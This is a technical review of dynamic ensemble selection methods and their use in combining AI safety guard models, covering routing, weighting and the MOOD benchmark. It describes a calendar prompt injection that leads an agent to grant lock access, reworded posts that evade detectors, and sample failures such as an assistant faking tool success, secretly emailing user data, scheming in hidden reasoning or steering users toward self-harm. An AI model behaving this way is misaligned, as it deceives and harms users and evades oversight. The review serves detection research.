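Since the 1990s, long before guard models existed, researchers working on dynamic selection have measured each classifier's accuracy on examples similar to the input and let the more accurate ones decide the verdict. Their experiments test the whole method, from finding neighbours to the final verdict, but the main benchmarks use general tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease or judging credit risk.

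### The shared procedure

The methods differ mainly in how they score a member. Otherwise they follow much the same procedure, and *FedDES* (2026) still describes its last three steps as standard:

1. Train a pool of members. Most of the experiments below use 100 perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, and train each one on a different random resample of the training data (a technique called bagging).
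2. Set aside a reference set and record which of its examples each member classifies correctly.
3. For a new input, find the k closest reference examples. Seven is a common choice.
4. Score each member on those neighbours.
5. Let the best member decide, let several good members vote, or give every member a weight.

The reference set should exclude training examples because a member may have memorised them. Step 2 runs only once, but every new input requires a search through the reference set. *BPE* (2026) argues that relying on a reference set and a neighbour search makes the method hard to scale to larger, higher-dimensional data, and instead builds profiles of the models' own behaviour.

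### Four simple rules

Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer proposed two rules in 1997. Overall local accuracy (OLA) is the share of the k neighbours that a member classifies correctly, and the member with the highest share decides the verdict. Local class accuracy (LCA) looks only at the neighbours to which the member gives the same label as it gives the input:

LCA_m(x) = (neighbours that m labels like x, correctly) / (all neighbours that m labels like x).

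If a guard flags the input, its LCA is the share of its flags on neighbouring examples that were right. LCA therefore measures the reliability of flags and passes separately, as the log-odds rule with two error rates does. It is undefined if the guard flagged none of the neighbours, which would happen often where harm is rare.

Ko, Sabourin and Britto introduced the K-Nearest Oracles (KNORA) rules in 2008. Under KNORA-Eliminate, only members that classify every neighbour correctly can vote. If no member qualifies, the rule drops the farthest neighbour and repeats the check. KNORA-Union gives each member one vote for every neighbour it classified correctly, so members that misclassified some neighbours can still vote.

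Descriptions of KNORA-Eliminate differ on what happens when every member misclassifies even the nearest neighbour. In *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection* (2018), the rule falls back on the members that match the highest accuracy in the original neighbourhood. In *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022), it falls back on the whole pool.

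The rules can give opposite verdicts on the same evidence. In the example below, guards A and C flag an input and guard B passes it. The table lists their verdicts on the seven nearest reference examples, starting with the nearest.

| Neighbour | Correct label | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) |
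| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe (wrong) |
| 6 | Unsafe | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) |
| 7 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe |
| Overall local accuracy | | 5/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Local class accuracy | | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

OLA chooses guard A, which flags the input. No guard is correct on all of the nearest seven, six or five neighbours, so KNORA-Eliminate reduces the set to the nearest four. Only guard B is correct on all four, and it passes the input. LCA also chooses B, because three of the four neighbours B passed were classified correctly, compared with one of the two A flagged. KNORA-Union flags the input by nine votes to four.

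KNORA-Eliminate ignores B's three errors because they lie farther away. That makes sense if reliability changes quickly with distance, but it leaves only four examples, and a member that guesses at random gets all four right one time in 16. In a larger pool, it is more likely that some member will have a perfect local record by luck. If 100 members err independently and each has a true local accuracy of 0.7, about eight will classify all seven neighbours correctly by chance. Shrinking each member's local record towards its global accuracy would limit this effect, but none of the four rules does this.

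### Learning which members to trust

Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2018), in *META-DES*, replaced the fixed rule with a second classifier that predicts whether a member will be right on the input. Its output is an explicit estimate of r_m(x). In their experiments it receives 21 numbers about each member:

- whether the member classified each of the seven neighbours correctly (seven numbers);
- the probability it gave for each neighbour (seven numbers);
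- its overall local accuracy (one number);
- whether it was right on the five reference examples that produced the most similar pattern of verdicts across the whole pool (five numbers);
- the distance from the input to its decision boundary, which serves as its confidence (one number).

The fourth group contains five examples on which the members agreed and disagreed in much the same way as they did on the input. These examples need not resemble the input in content, so finding them requires no embedding. The other measures can compensate when the ordinary neighbours are misleading.

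The second classifier trains only on examples where the pool's agreement falls below 70%, since choosing among members matters most there. Each example supplies one training case per member, so 200 examples and 100 members could yield 20,000 cases. These cases contain less information than 20,000 independent ones would, because they all come from the same 200 examples.

In *META-DES.H*, Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018) compared three ways of using the estimate. The first keeps only the members whose estimated probability of being right exceeds 0.5 and gives them equal votes. The second keeps all members and weights their votes by the estimate. The hybrid selects members as the first does and weights their votes as the second does. On 30 datasets, the methods' average ranks were 2.15, 1.98 and 1.86 respectively, where lower is better. Their average accuracies were within 0.05 percentage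 points of each other, and by a Friedman test, rank differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the methods performed equally well.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer weighting to selection, or the reverse. It also didn't test log-odds weights, because it used the estimated probabilities themselves as weights. In the hybrid, these weights can only range from 0.5 to 1, so no vote counts more than twice as much as another.

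Better reliability estimates did not clearly improve the ensemble either. Replacing the neural network that made the estimates with naive Bayes, a simpler model, improved the prediction of which members would be right (p = 0.007) but did not significantly improve the ensemble's accuracy (p = 0.30).

### How much dynamic selection gained

The most useful baseline is a plain vote of the whole pool, because it needs no reference set. In the original META-DES experiments, a vote of 100 bagged perceptrons averaged 79.5% accuracy over 30 datasets, and META-DES averaged 82.9%. META-DES also had the highest accuracy on 24 of the 30 datasets when compared with static methods, including boosting, the single best member and a fixed selection of half the pool.

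The simple rules did much worse than this. On 26 datasets, META-DES beat the plain vote by 2.8 percentage points on average and KNORA-Eliminate beat it by 0.2, while OLA fell 0.6 points below it. These averages exclude two datasets whose figures conflict between the paper's tables, as well as Banana and Lithuanian, two artificial datasets with curved class boundaries that suit local selection unusually well. OLA gained 14 and 16 points on the two artificial datasets.

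An oracle that picks a correct member whenever one exists averaged 96.4% accuracy on the 30 datasets. This is a very generous standard, though papers on dynamic selection often treat the gap between a method and the oracle as room for improvement. For example, a pool of two guards, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing, has an oracle accuracy of 100%, although neither guard's verdicts contain any information about the input. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) points out that selection can miss a competent member even when the pool is guaranteed to contain one.

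A different baseline classifies an example by a vote over its neighbours' own labels, without using the ensemble members. Cruz and colleagues compared 18 dynamic selection methods with this nearest-neighbour method on 30 datasets, using 100 perceptrons and seven neighbours. The table gives average accuracies for the rules described above.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| META-DES | 83.2% |
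| KNORA-Union | 81.7% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 80.4% |
| Overall local accuracy | 79.9% |
| Local class accuracy | 79.6% |
| Vote of the seven neighbours' labels | 77.4% |

The eight most accurate methods in the study all let several members vote. This fits the earlier point about luck, since a rule that relies on one member is more affected when that member's good record is due to chance. The study had no static ensemble as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much selection adds to a plain vote.

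It does suggest when judging members by their accuracy on the neighbours works better than copying the neighbours' labels. The researchers measured how hard each test example was by the share of its neighbours whose labels differed from its own. When this share was below 0.4, the nearest-neighbour vote did best. At about 0.7, the vote's accuracy was near 5%, while the best selection methods exceeded 50%. Near a boundary between classes, most of an example's neighbours can belong to a different class, but a member that classifies both sides of the boundary correctly will still be accurate on them.

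The size of this contrast follows partly from how the measure is defined, because a vote of the neighbours' labels will usually be wrong when most of them differ from the correct label. Operators can't use the measure to sort live traffic, since it requires each input's true label. The advantage of selection also depends on the pool, because selection succeeds on hard examples only if at least one classifier is right on both sides of the nearby decision boundary.

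### When the neighbourhood is wrong

Every rule relies on the neighbours having correct labels and resembling the input in the ways that affect the members' errors. If each reference label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 30% of seven-example neighbourhoods will contain at least one wrong label. A wrong label changes each member's OLA by only one seventh, but under KNORA-Eliminate it can remove every member that predicted the example's true class. The remaining members are then likely to have overfitted to the same kind of noise.

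In *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018) tested how much this matters on nine datasets, using ten bagged perceptrons and seven neighbours. KNORA-Eliminate did worse than the static ensemble on five of the nine. They then tried two fixes.

The first repair, edited nearest neighbours, deletes a reference example if its label differs from the one its own nearest neighbours would give it. This removes isolated labels and smooths the boundary between classes. The second repair changes the distance. For each reference example x_i it finds R_i, the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and then uses

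adaptive distance = d(x, x_i) / R_i.

For instance, an example 0.3 away from the input with R_i = 0.1 gets an adaptive distance of 3, while an example 0.5 away with R_i = 0.5 gets an adaptive distance of 1 and so counts as closer. Examples deep inside their own class thus replace those near a boundary, where wrong labels are more likely.

Together, the repairs gave significantly higher accuracy than KNORA-Eliminate alone on five datasets. The best result was on image segmentation, where accuracy rose from 59.1% to 88.7% when the filter checked each example against one neighbour, but only to 63.9% when it used three. On the Vehicle dataset, checking against one neighbour cut accuracy from 81.2% to 71.7%. The adaptive distance was more dependable. On its own, it raised accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, though usually by less than the best combination.

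Filtering a safety reference set would be risky because the filter can't distinguish a correctly labelled jailbreak surrounded by harmless requests from a labelling error, so it would delete both. These jailbreaks are often the only evidence of where a guard fails. Sending contested labels back to human reviewers would be slower but would keep that evidence.

### Tests on text embeddings

Recent work has applied the older rules to text embeddings, including those from large language models. In *DRES*, Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues (2025) used these rules to detect fake news. They trained ten kinds of classifier on each of 14 text representations, from older word vectors to BERT, Llama 3 and Mistral, to form an ensemble of 140 classifiers. Their three English datasets contain political claims (Liar), tweets about COVID-19 (COVID) and news articles (GM).

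The method first chooses a representation for each input, then applies a rule such as KNORA-Eliminate to the ten classifiers trained on that representation. To choose the representation, it finds the input's five nearest training examples in each one and averages their hardness, which is the share of an example's own neighbours that have a different label. It picks the representation with the lowest average. This step measures how cleanly the labels separate near the input and does not consider how accurate any classifier has been.

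The researchers tested each step separately and reported macro F1, which averages F1 over the classes.

| Method | Liar | COVID | GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of all 140 members | 0.243 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| Stack of the ten Mistral members | 0.260 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| KNORA-Eliminate on the Mistral members | 0.299 | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| Choice of representation only | 0.345 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Both steps | 0.371 | 0.961 | 0.982 |

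Farhangian and colleagues measure the gain from classifier selection against the stack of all 140 members, which gives 5.6 points on Liar. But that selection used only the Mistral members, so the stack of those ten is a fairer baseline. Against it the gains are 3.9, 0.5 and 1.2 points. On all three datasets, choosing the representation helped more than choosing among the classifiers, so the definition of the neighbourhood may matter at least as much as the scoring rule. (The paper's main comparison gives higher scores for both steps on COVID and GM, 0.973 and 0.986.)

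This is closer to content moderation than the older benchmarks, but the ensemble members were still small classifiers trained for the experiment. The researchers used cross-validation within each dataset, so the neighbours came from the same source as the test inputs. They didn't test fake news written by language models, and they warn that Llama 3 and Mistral may have been trained on some of the data.

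Part of the gain from selection might come from excluding weak members. *Selecting and combining complementary feature representations and classifiers for hate speech detection* (Cruz, de Sousa and Cavalcanti, 2022) used the same subset of members for every input. The researchers chose members that complement each other, using a measure of how often two classifiers fail on the same example. On four hate-speech datasets, the chosen subset significantly outperformed the combination of all the models. An experiment on local selection should therefore include a well-chosen fixed subset as a baseline. Without one, the experiment may attribute a gain to the use of neighbours when a fixed subset would have produced it too.

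### Differences from guard models

The older benchmarks were mostly small tables of measurements. Of the 30 datasets, 19 had fewer than 1,000 examples and none had more than 60 measurements per example. In the META-DES experiments, the reference set for Wine, the smallest dataset, had about 44 examples, so seven neighbours made up about a sixth of it. Distances in such tables are also easier to interpret than distances between embeddings, where two texts can be close because they share a topic, a language or a style.

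Cruz and colleagues chose perceptrons as ensemble members partly because weak classifiers make differences between selection methods easier to see, and trained them on different resamples to make their errors diverse. An ensemble of guards, by contrast, typically has a few strong members, often with overlapping training data.

Strong members are also harder to rank. If two guards have true local accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 and err independently, the better guard scores higher on seven neighbours only 40% of the time. They tie in 43% of cases, and the worse guard scores higher in 16%.

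The most serious difference is in the test data. The benchmark experiments split each dataset at random, so the reference set and the test set followed the same distribution. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that any mismatch between the two may reduce accuracy. Guard models normally face such a mismatch when they encounter new jailbreaks or a new language, and the benchmarks don't measure how it affects accuracy.

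*On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) tested how well the META-DES selector transfers between datasets, using 11 datasets and pools of ten perceptrons. Average accuracy was 77.5% when the selector was trained on one dataset and used on another, compared with 84.4% when it was trained and used on the same dataset. On the Sonar dataset, training the selector on a different dataset lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 53.1%. A selector trained on all 11 datasets together averaged 83.1%.

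In the transfer test, the pool of classifiers and the reference set still came from the new dataset, so each classifier's local record was as relevant as before. Only the relation between that record and the classifier's competence was learned from other data. A safety team that moves a selector to a new kind of traffic without collecting new reference labels would have neither relevant local records nor a relation learned from that traffic.

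## Experiments that weight or route guard models input by input

### Routing by type of threat

Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard by fine-tuning five copies of a small guard model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, each on a different group of threats: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. Each of these experts lists the violations it finds in its own domain and returns "none" for everything else, including violations that belong to another expert.

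A sixth model, the router, reads the conversation first and names the domains that seem relevant. RouteGuard runs only the experts for those domains and merges their lists. If the router names no domain (the null route), the conversation passes without further checks. Some conversations need several experts. In one test case, a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and the AI agent reading the calendar follows it. The correct labels fall into three domains: agent safety, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct.

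The null route makes the router itself a guard model. RouteGuard flags a conversation only if the router names a domain and a chosen expert then finds a violation, so no expert can catch a harm that the router missed. The largest router has 8 billion parameters, while the five experts have 3 billion in total. Running every expert on every input would probably take less compute than running that router, so routing has to be justified by its accuracy.

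Mo and colleagues tested the system with GuardZoo, their benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, relabelled with 15 categories of harm. They held out two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which together contain 6,663 conversations. They used 80% of the rest for training and 20% for testing on sources seen in training.

| System | Accuracy, known sources | F1, known sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, new sources |
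|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard with 8B router | 89.2% | 91.5 | 87.1% | 66.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 90.5 | 84.8% | 66.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 89.0% | 91.3 | 81.5% | 36.9 |
| Same experts, neural-network router | 78.5% | 80.4 | 83.4% | 51.0 |
| Same experts, nearest-neighbour router | 71.3% | 71.5 | 79.5% | 29.5 |

On known sources, RouteGuard performs almost the same as a single guard fine-tuned on the same data. On new sources, its F1 is far higher than that of Qwen3Guard-8B, the model its router was built from, but only 0.2 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3.

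RouteGuard and Llama Guard have similar F1 scores but make different errors. Their accuracy and F1 scores imply that Llama Guard caught about 140 more unsafe conversations than RouteGuard but also raised about 300 more false alarms. An operator who considers a missed harm more than about twice as bad as a false alarm would prefer Llama Guard at these thresholds.

RouteGuard has a clearer advantage in naming the kind of harm. On unsafe conversations from the new sources, its F1 across all category labels was 53.0, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard. More accurate category labels matter to an operator who handles self-harm differently from fraud, but they don't change whether the system flags the input.

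RouteGuard's accuracy also depends on the size of its router. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, the five specialists did not make up for the router's errors, and accuracy on known sources was 86.3%, slightly below the 87.4% of a single fine-tuned guard the same size as the router.

### What the nearest-neighbour router tested

The nearest-neighbour router did worst in both tests, but this doesn't necessarily count against local weighting, because the router didn't measure how accurate the experts were near the input. It embedded the conversation, found the closest training conversations and pooled their threat labels. If most of the neighbours were cyberattacks, it would call the cybersecurity expert even if that expert had misclassified all of them.

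The method therefore resembles the baseline used by Cruz and colleagues, which takes a vote of the neighbours' labels, rather than the rules that score each member on the neighbours. Its result shows that neighbours in this embedding poorly predicted the type of threat. On the new sources, the system caught about 285 unsafe conversations, calculated as above, while RouteGuard with the 8B router caught about 850. The null route may explain part of the gap, because an unsafe input surrounded by safe examples passes without reaching any expert.

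Replacing the threat labels with accuracy records could lead to selecting the wrong expert, because an expert counts as correct when it returns "none" for a harm outside its domain. Suppose 18 of an input's 20 neighbours are hate speech and two are safe. The cybersecurity expert returns "none" for all 20 and scores 20 out of 20. The social-risk expert flags 15 of the 18 hate speech examples and passes both safe ones, so it scores 17. Selecting the more accurate expert would then favour the one that never flags hate speech. Scoring both experts on whether they correctly classify the conversation as safe or unsafe avoids this, because the cybersecurity expert's score falls to two out of 20.

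Mo and colleagues came closer to routing by correctness in another experiment. They trained five guards on all 15 categories, changing only the random seed. For each training input, they tried every combination of a given number of guards and recorded the one whose pooled output best matched the correct labels. They then trained a router to predict that combination. With a 0.6B router, choosing two guards gave a slightly higher F1, averaged over categories, than RouteGuard's specialists. With a 4B router, RouteGuard improved, while the two-guard method hardly changed.

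They conclude that routing among overlapping experts offers limited benefit. This result may reflect the choice of members more than routing itself, because guards that differ only in their random seed probably make most of the same errors. If two guards agree on 96% of inputs, even a perfect router between them can change the outcome on only 4%. A fairer test of routing by correctness would use guards trained on different data or built by different developers.

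The specialists themselves provide better evidence that reliability varies with the input. The table gives F1 averaged over the categories in each domain.

| Domain | 0.6B specialist | 0.6B general guard | 8B general guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

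The small agent-safety expert scores 11 points higher than a general guard 13 times its size, so an ensemble that identifies agent conversations should rely on it heavily. But the expert for non-violent misconduct is slightly worse than a general guard of the same size. RouteGuard still sends those inputs to the expert because it routes by threat type, on the assumption that the matching expert is best. A system that measured accuracy in each domain could send them to the general guard instead.

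Routing by threat also makes it easier to add a new member. Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one at a time, training a new expert for each and leaving the earlier experts unchanged. They then updated the router with a 20% sample of data from all the domains. Single guards fine-tuned on one domain after another became worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard retained more of this ability. The method doesn't help with harms that haven't been labelled, because the new expert and the updated router both need labelled examples.

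### Weighting detectors by the stability of their scores

The system in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, called ARHOCD, combines all its members and needs no labelled neighbours at run time. It is meant to catch users who reword a harmful post until a detector passes it. A language model first writes N new versions of the post that keep its meaning. Five detectors, BERT and four related language models, then score the original and every new version. The scores form a matrix with one row per detector and one column per version, and the final score is

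S = Σ_m Σ_n w_{m,n} p_{m,n},

where p_{m,n} is detector m's score for version n. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The new versions help because an attacker has usually found one wording that fools the detector, and other wordings of the same message may not. The paper supports this with a lower bound on the probability that the average score of one detector gives the correct verdict:

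P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) δ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the detector's score across wordings, and δ is the distance between its expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2 and there are nine new versions, the bound is 0.90.

The bound holds only if the detector's expected score is on the correct side of the threshold, so it doesn't cover messages that the detector misjudges in most wordings. The calculation also treats the scores as uncorrelated across wordings. If their correlation were 0.5, the bound in this example would fall to 0.45, and adding more wordings could not raise it above 0.50.

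#### The variance prior

ARHOCD starts from a prior belief about each weight, which training later adjusts. The prior is a log-normal distribution, so the logarithm of the unnormalised weight follows a Gaussian. The mean of that Gaussian is

exp(−α σ_n²) + exp(−β σ_m²),

where σ_n² is the variance of the five detectors' scores on version n, σ_m² is the variance of detector m's scores across versions, and α and β are positive constants. A version on which the detectors disagree gets less weight, and so does a detector whose scores change when the wording changes. The effect is limited. Each exponential lies between zero and one, so on any one version a detector's typical prior weight can be at most e, or about 2.7, times another's.

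The argument for this prior starts from the mean squared error of a detector's scores on one message. With y = 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = variance of the scores + (average score − y)².

The paper assumes that the second part has about the same expected value for every detector, because the detectors' average scores are similar over many samples. If so, the detector with the lowest variance has the lowest error.

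Averages that are similar over many samples can differ on one message. Suppose the system has four versions of a harmful post. Detector A scores all four 0.20. Detector B scores three of them 0.95 and the fourth 0.55. A's variance is zero and B's is 0.03, so the prior favours A. But A is wrong by the same amount every time, and its mean squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.05 for B.

The prior can change the verdict in this case. A plain average of the eight scores is 0.525, which flags the post at a threshold of 0.5. With β at 10 and the typical weights under the detector part of the prior, A gets 56% of the weight and the score falls to 0.48, so the post passes. Weighting the versions as well, with α also at 10, lowers the score to 0.47. The prior gives the most weight to the fourth version, where the detectors disagree least because B comes closest to A's mistake.

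The paper's case study found that detectors with similar overall performance can differ greatly on specific samples, which weakens the assumption behind the prior. Stability probably helps identify a detector that one unusual wording has fooled, but it can't identify one that misunderstands the message in every wording, such as one that takes a joke in a game for a threat.

#### What training adds

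A neural network turns the matrix of scores into the final weights. It is trained to produce correct verdicts on labelled data and is penalised for weights far from the prior. The researchers alternate between training the detectors on one dataset and the weighting network on another, because detectors look more reliable than they are on examples they were trained on. Both datasets include posts altered by known attacks.

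The network can learn that some stable patterns of scores are often wrong but, like a stacked combiner, it doesn't receive the text. The weights also can't move the final score outside the range of scores in the matrix, so if every detector scores every version below the threshold, the post passes.

The researchers tested ARHOCD on 998 comments labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets labelled as rumours or not, and 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum. The detailed results are for the rumour dataset, which differs from the harms that guard models usually screen for. Three of the four attacks, which change characters, replace words or rephrase text, also appeared in training. The table shows results for the fourth, which combines changes at several levels and did not appear in training. The attack success rate is the share of altered tweets that fooled the system.

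| Weighting method | F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, the single detector with the highest F1 | 68.03 | 26.17% |
| Most confident detector for each version | 80.31 | 16.48% |
| Fixed weights | 80.35 | 14.80% |
| More weight to more confident scores | 80.46 | 15.26% |
| Learned weights without the variance prior | 80.84 | 14.21% |
| Variance prior without learning | 81.14 | 14.04% |
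| Full method | 82.03 | 13.16% |

The full method beats the best single detector by 14.0 points. Combining five detectors with fixed weights accounts for 12.3 of those points, and varying the weights for each input adds the other 1.7. On the known attacks, varying the weights adds 1.3 points, raising F1 from 83.56 to 84.85. The fixed weights can differ between detectors, so these figures aren't exactly gains over a plain average.

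Varying the weights raises accuracy under the new attack by 1.2 points, or about eight of the 643 tweets in the test set. The adversarial training matters more than the weights, since removing it lowers F1 under the same attack by 4.5 points.

The table also compares reliability signals under otherwise similar conditions. Giving more weight to confident scores barely improved F1 over fixed weights and let slightly more attacks through. The variance prior did better even without learning, despite its questionable assumption. This makes sense for attacks on wording, since an altered text can get a confident wrong score while its paraphrases get different ones. The result is little evidence of how the prior would do on new topics or languages, where a detector could be wrong on every version.

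Operators can also leave their existing detectors unchanged and train only the weighting network. The researchers report that ARHOCD still beat the alternatives this way, though it did worse than when they also updated the detectors. In both cases, the method uses a language model to write the new versions and needs five detector runs for each one, which would take a lot of compute if 8-billion-parameter guards replaced BERT.

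### Choosing between a small guard and a large one

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to save computation by using the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 for most inputs and an 8-billion-parameter guard only where it would correct the smaller guard's error. To create its training labels, they ran both guards on the WildGuardMix training set and labelled an example "hard" if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and "easy" otherwise. One hard example was a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the small guard labelled harmful.

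Hard examples make up only 5.1% of the WildGuardMix test set when both guards are versions of Llama Guard 3. An oracle that calls the large guard on exactly those examples reaches an F1 of 81.0, compared with 66.4 for the small guard and 70.5 for the large one.

The router is a probe, a small neural network that takes the small guard's activations as input. The guard computes these activations anyway, so the router adds little computation. When Lee and colleagues replaced them with features from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, the router overfitted severely and did much worse on unseen examples. An embedding that groups texts by topic may not group them by a particular guard's errors. This could also affect a nearest-neighbour method, so it is worth testing the members' own activations as the space in which to find neighbours.

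#### What the router's label leaves out

A router that wants the best verdict should choose the large guard whenever it is more reliable on inputs like x. The difference in reliability is

r_large(x) − r_small(x) = P(small wrong, large right | x) − P(small right, large wrong | x).

SafeRoute's label reflects only how often the large guard corrects the small one, not how often it replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. Suppose that, on one type of input, the first happens 10% of the time and the second 15%. Calling the large guard then lowers accuracy on those inputs by five percentage points, but the router is trained on labels that reflect only the 10%.

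The training procedure makes such calls more likely. Lee and colleagues filled about half of each training batch with hard examples to give the router enough of them to learn from. If 5% of all examples are hard, a router trained this way should score an input at about 0.68 when its true probability of being hard is 10%, so it would call the large guard at a threshold of 0.5. The score can still rank inputs well, but it would need to be corrected before being used in a weighting rule based on log-odds.

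Lee and colleagues also prove that the system's expected loss exceeds the oracle's by at most M√e, where e is the share of inputs the router sends to the wrong guard and M measures how much the two guards' losses differ. The bound is loose. A router that never calls the large guard is wrong on only the 5.1% of WildGuardMix inputs that are hard, so its bound is 0.23M, even though it performs no better than the small guard alone.

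#### Results on familiar and new datasets

The table gives F1 scores with Llama Guard 3 as both the small and the large guard. Only the first two of the six test sets come from the same source as the router's training data. The confidence rule calls the large guard when the entropy of the small guard's output exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence below about 89%.

| Test set | Small guard | Large guard | Confidence rule | SafeRoute | Oracle |
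|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 66.4 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 81.0 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 75.2 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| ToxicChat | 34.1 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 60.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 67.9 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| XSTest | 85.3 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 93.2 |
| HarmBench | 78.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

On familiar data, SafeRoute has a higher F1 than either of its members. On the four new datasets, its F1 is similar to the large guard's but 0.3 to 3.7 points lower, so the learned estimate of relative reliability no longer improves on the better member. SafeRoute still saves time, taking 39% to 50% as long as the large guard across the six test sets.

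The results change somewhat when the large guard comes from a different developer. With IBM's Granite Guardian 3 8B, SafeRoute beat the large guard by 3.5 points on XSTest and 1.4 on HarmBench, but lost by 4.2 points on ToxicChat and 1.6 on the OpenAI set. The oracle's F1 on ToxicChat was 74.8, up from 60.9 for the Llama pair. Granite Guardian alone scored only 56.7, so much of that increase comes from the two guards' errors overlapping less, but the router could not exploit this on new data.

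SafeRoute identified hard examples better on average, with a routing F1 of 0.50 against 0.35 for the confidence rule, but the confidence rule gave slightly better verdicts on the OpenAI set and HarmBench. Sending an easy example to the large guard counts as a routing error, but it usually only makes the verdict slower.

A single cut-off also makes confidence signals hard to compare. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to better match observed frequencies, made the small guard so much less confident that the rule with the same cut-off took longer than running the large guard alone. Temperature scaling keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so a lower cut-off would have restored the original rule, and the slowdown is not evidence that calibration damaged the signal.

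Lee and colleagues also counted how often the router called the large guard for each type of jailbreak in HarmBench. Both the router and the oracle called it most often for PAP, a persuasion-based attack, and less often for GCG, a well-known attack that was probably in the small guard's training data. The router had learned some real differences between kinds of input, even though its F1 didn't exceed the large guard's.

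Its main limitation is that it reads only the small guard's activations. These may show that the small guard is likely to be wrong, but they contain no direct information about whether the large guard would be right. Lee and colleagues found that adding the large guard's activations improved accuracy, but computing them meant running the large guard on every input, which removed the saving. An ensemble that already runs all its members would have those activations available.

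### Gains over single guards and fixed weights

Local weighting has to beat fixed combinations, which apply one rule to every input. Jiao and colleagues' best fixed stack gained 1.0 point of F1 over the best single detector. The next table gives the corresponding F1 gains for the systems above.

| System | Signal | Labels used to train it | Shift tested | Gain over best single guard | Gain over equal weights |
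|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | Predicted type of threat | Categories of harm | New sources | +0.2 over a separate fine-tuned guard | Not reported |
| Nearest-neighbour router | Neighbours' types of threat | Categories of harm | New sources | −36.6 against the same guard | Not reported |
| ARHOCD | Stability and pattern of scores | Rumour or not, with altered texts | New attack | +14.0 | Not reported; +1.7 over fixed weights |
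| SafeRoute, Llama pair | Small guard's activations | Which guard was right | None (WildGuardMix) | +2.9 | Not reported |
| SafeRoute, Llama pair | Small guard's activations | Which guard was right | New datasets | −3.7 to −0.3 | Not reported |

Only ARHOCD includes a comparison with fixed weights, and it combines small text classifiers rather than guard models. SafeRoute's closest comparison is with a random choice between its two guards, which it beat by 1.4 to 8.4 points on the new datasets. Random choice is a much weaker baseline than averaging the guards' scores, because averaging lets one guard's score offset the other's errors. Averaging would also have required no router or new labels.

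## Experiments that add distance from the training data to a guard model

The systems that weight or route guards don't measure how far an input lies from the training data. The main experiments that use this distance add it to the output of a single guard, so they test whether unfamiliar inputs tend to be harmful. The most careful experiment uses MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built around failures absent from their guards' training data.

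### How MOOD keeps the failures unseen

Feng and colleagues trained their own guards from the pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 language models instead of testing existing guards on new harms. Such a test would soon lose its value, because developers would add any newly published failure to the next training set. They trained the guards on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations. To build this set, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model answer them at a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each answer was, and the score determined the label.

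Four of the seven unseen failures involve unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks, including requests in simple ciphers;
- deception about tools, where the assistant claims that a failed call succeeded or uses a tool that doesn't exist;
- hidden tool calls, such as emailing a user's data to someone before answering whether 17 is prime;
- insecure code.

The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unfamiliar answers. In the scheming set, the assistant's visible reasoning describes a harmful aim and a plan to conceal it. Another set contains extreme flattery, and the third contains answers that subtly steer users into harming themselves.

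To check that these failures were missing from training, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the guards' training conversations for each failure's defining property. The model flagged most of the properties in less than 3% of conversations, and they attribute most of those matches to the model's mistakes. Controlling behaviour was flagged in 7.8%, so it is the least clearly new of the seven. The pretraining data of the guards' underlying language models probably covered all these behaviours, so "unseen" here means unseen in safety training.

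### Two measures of unfamiliarity

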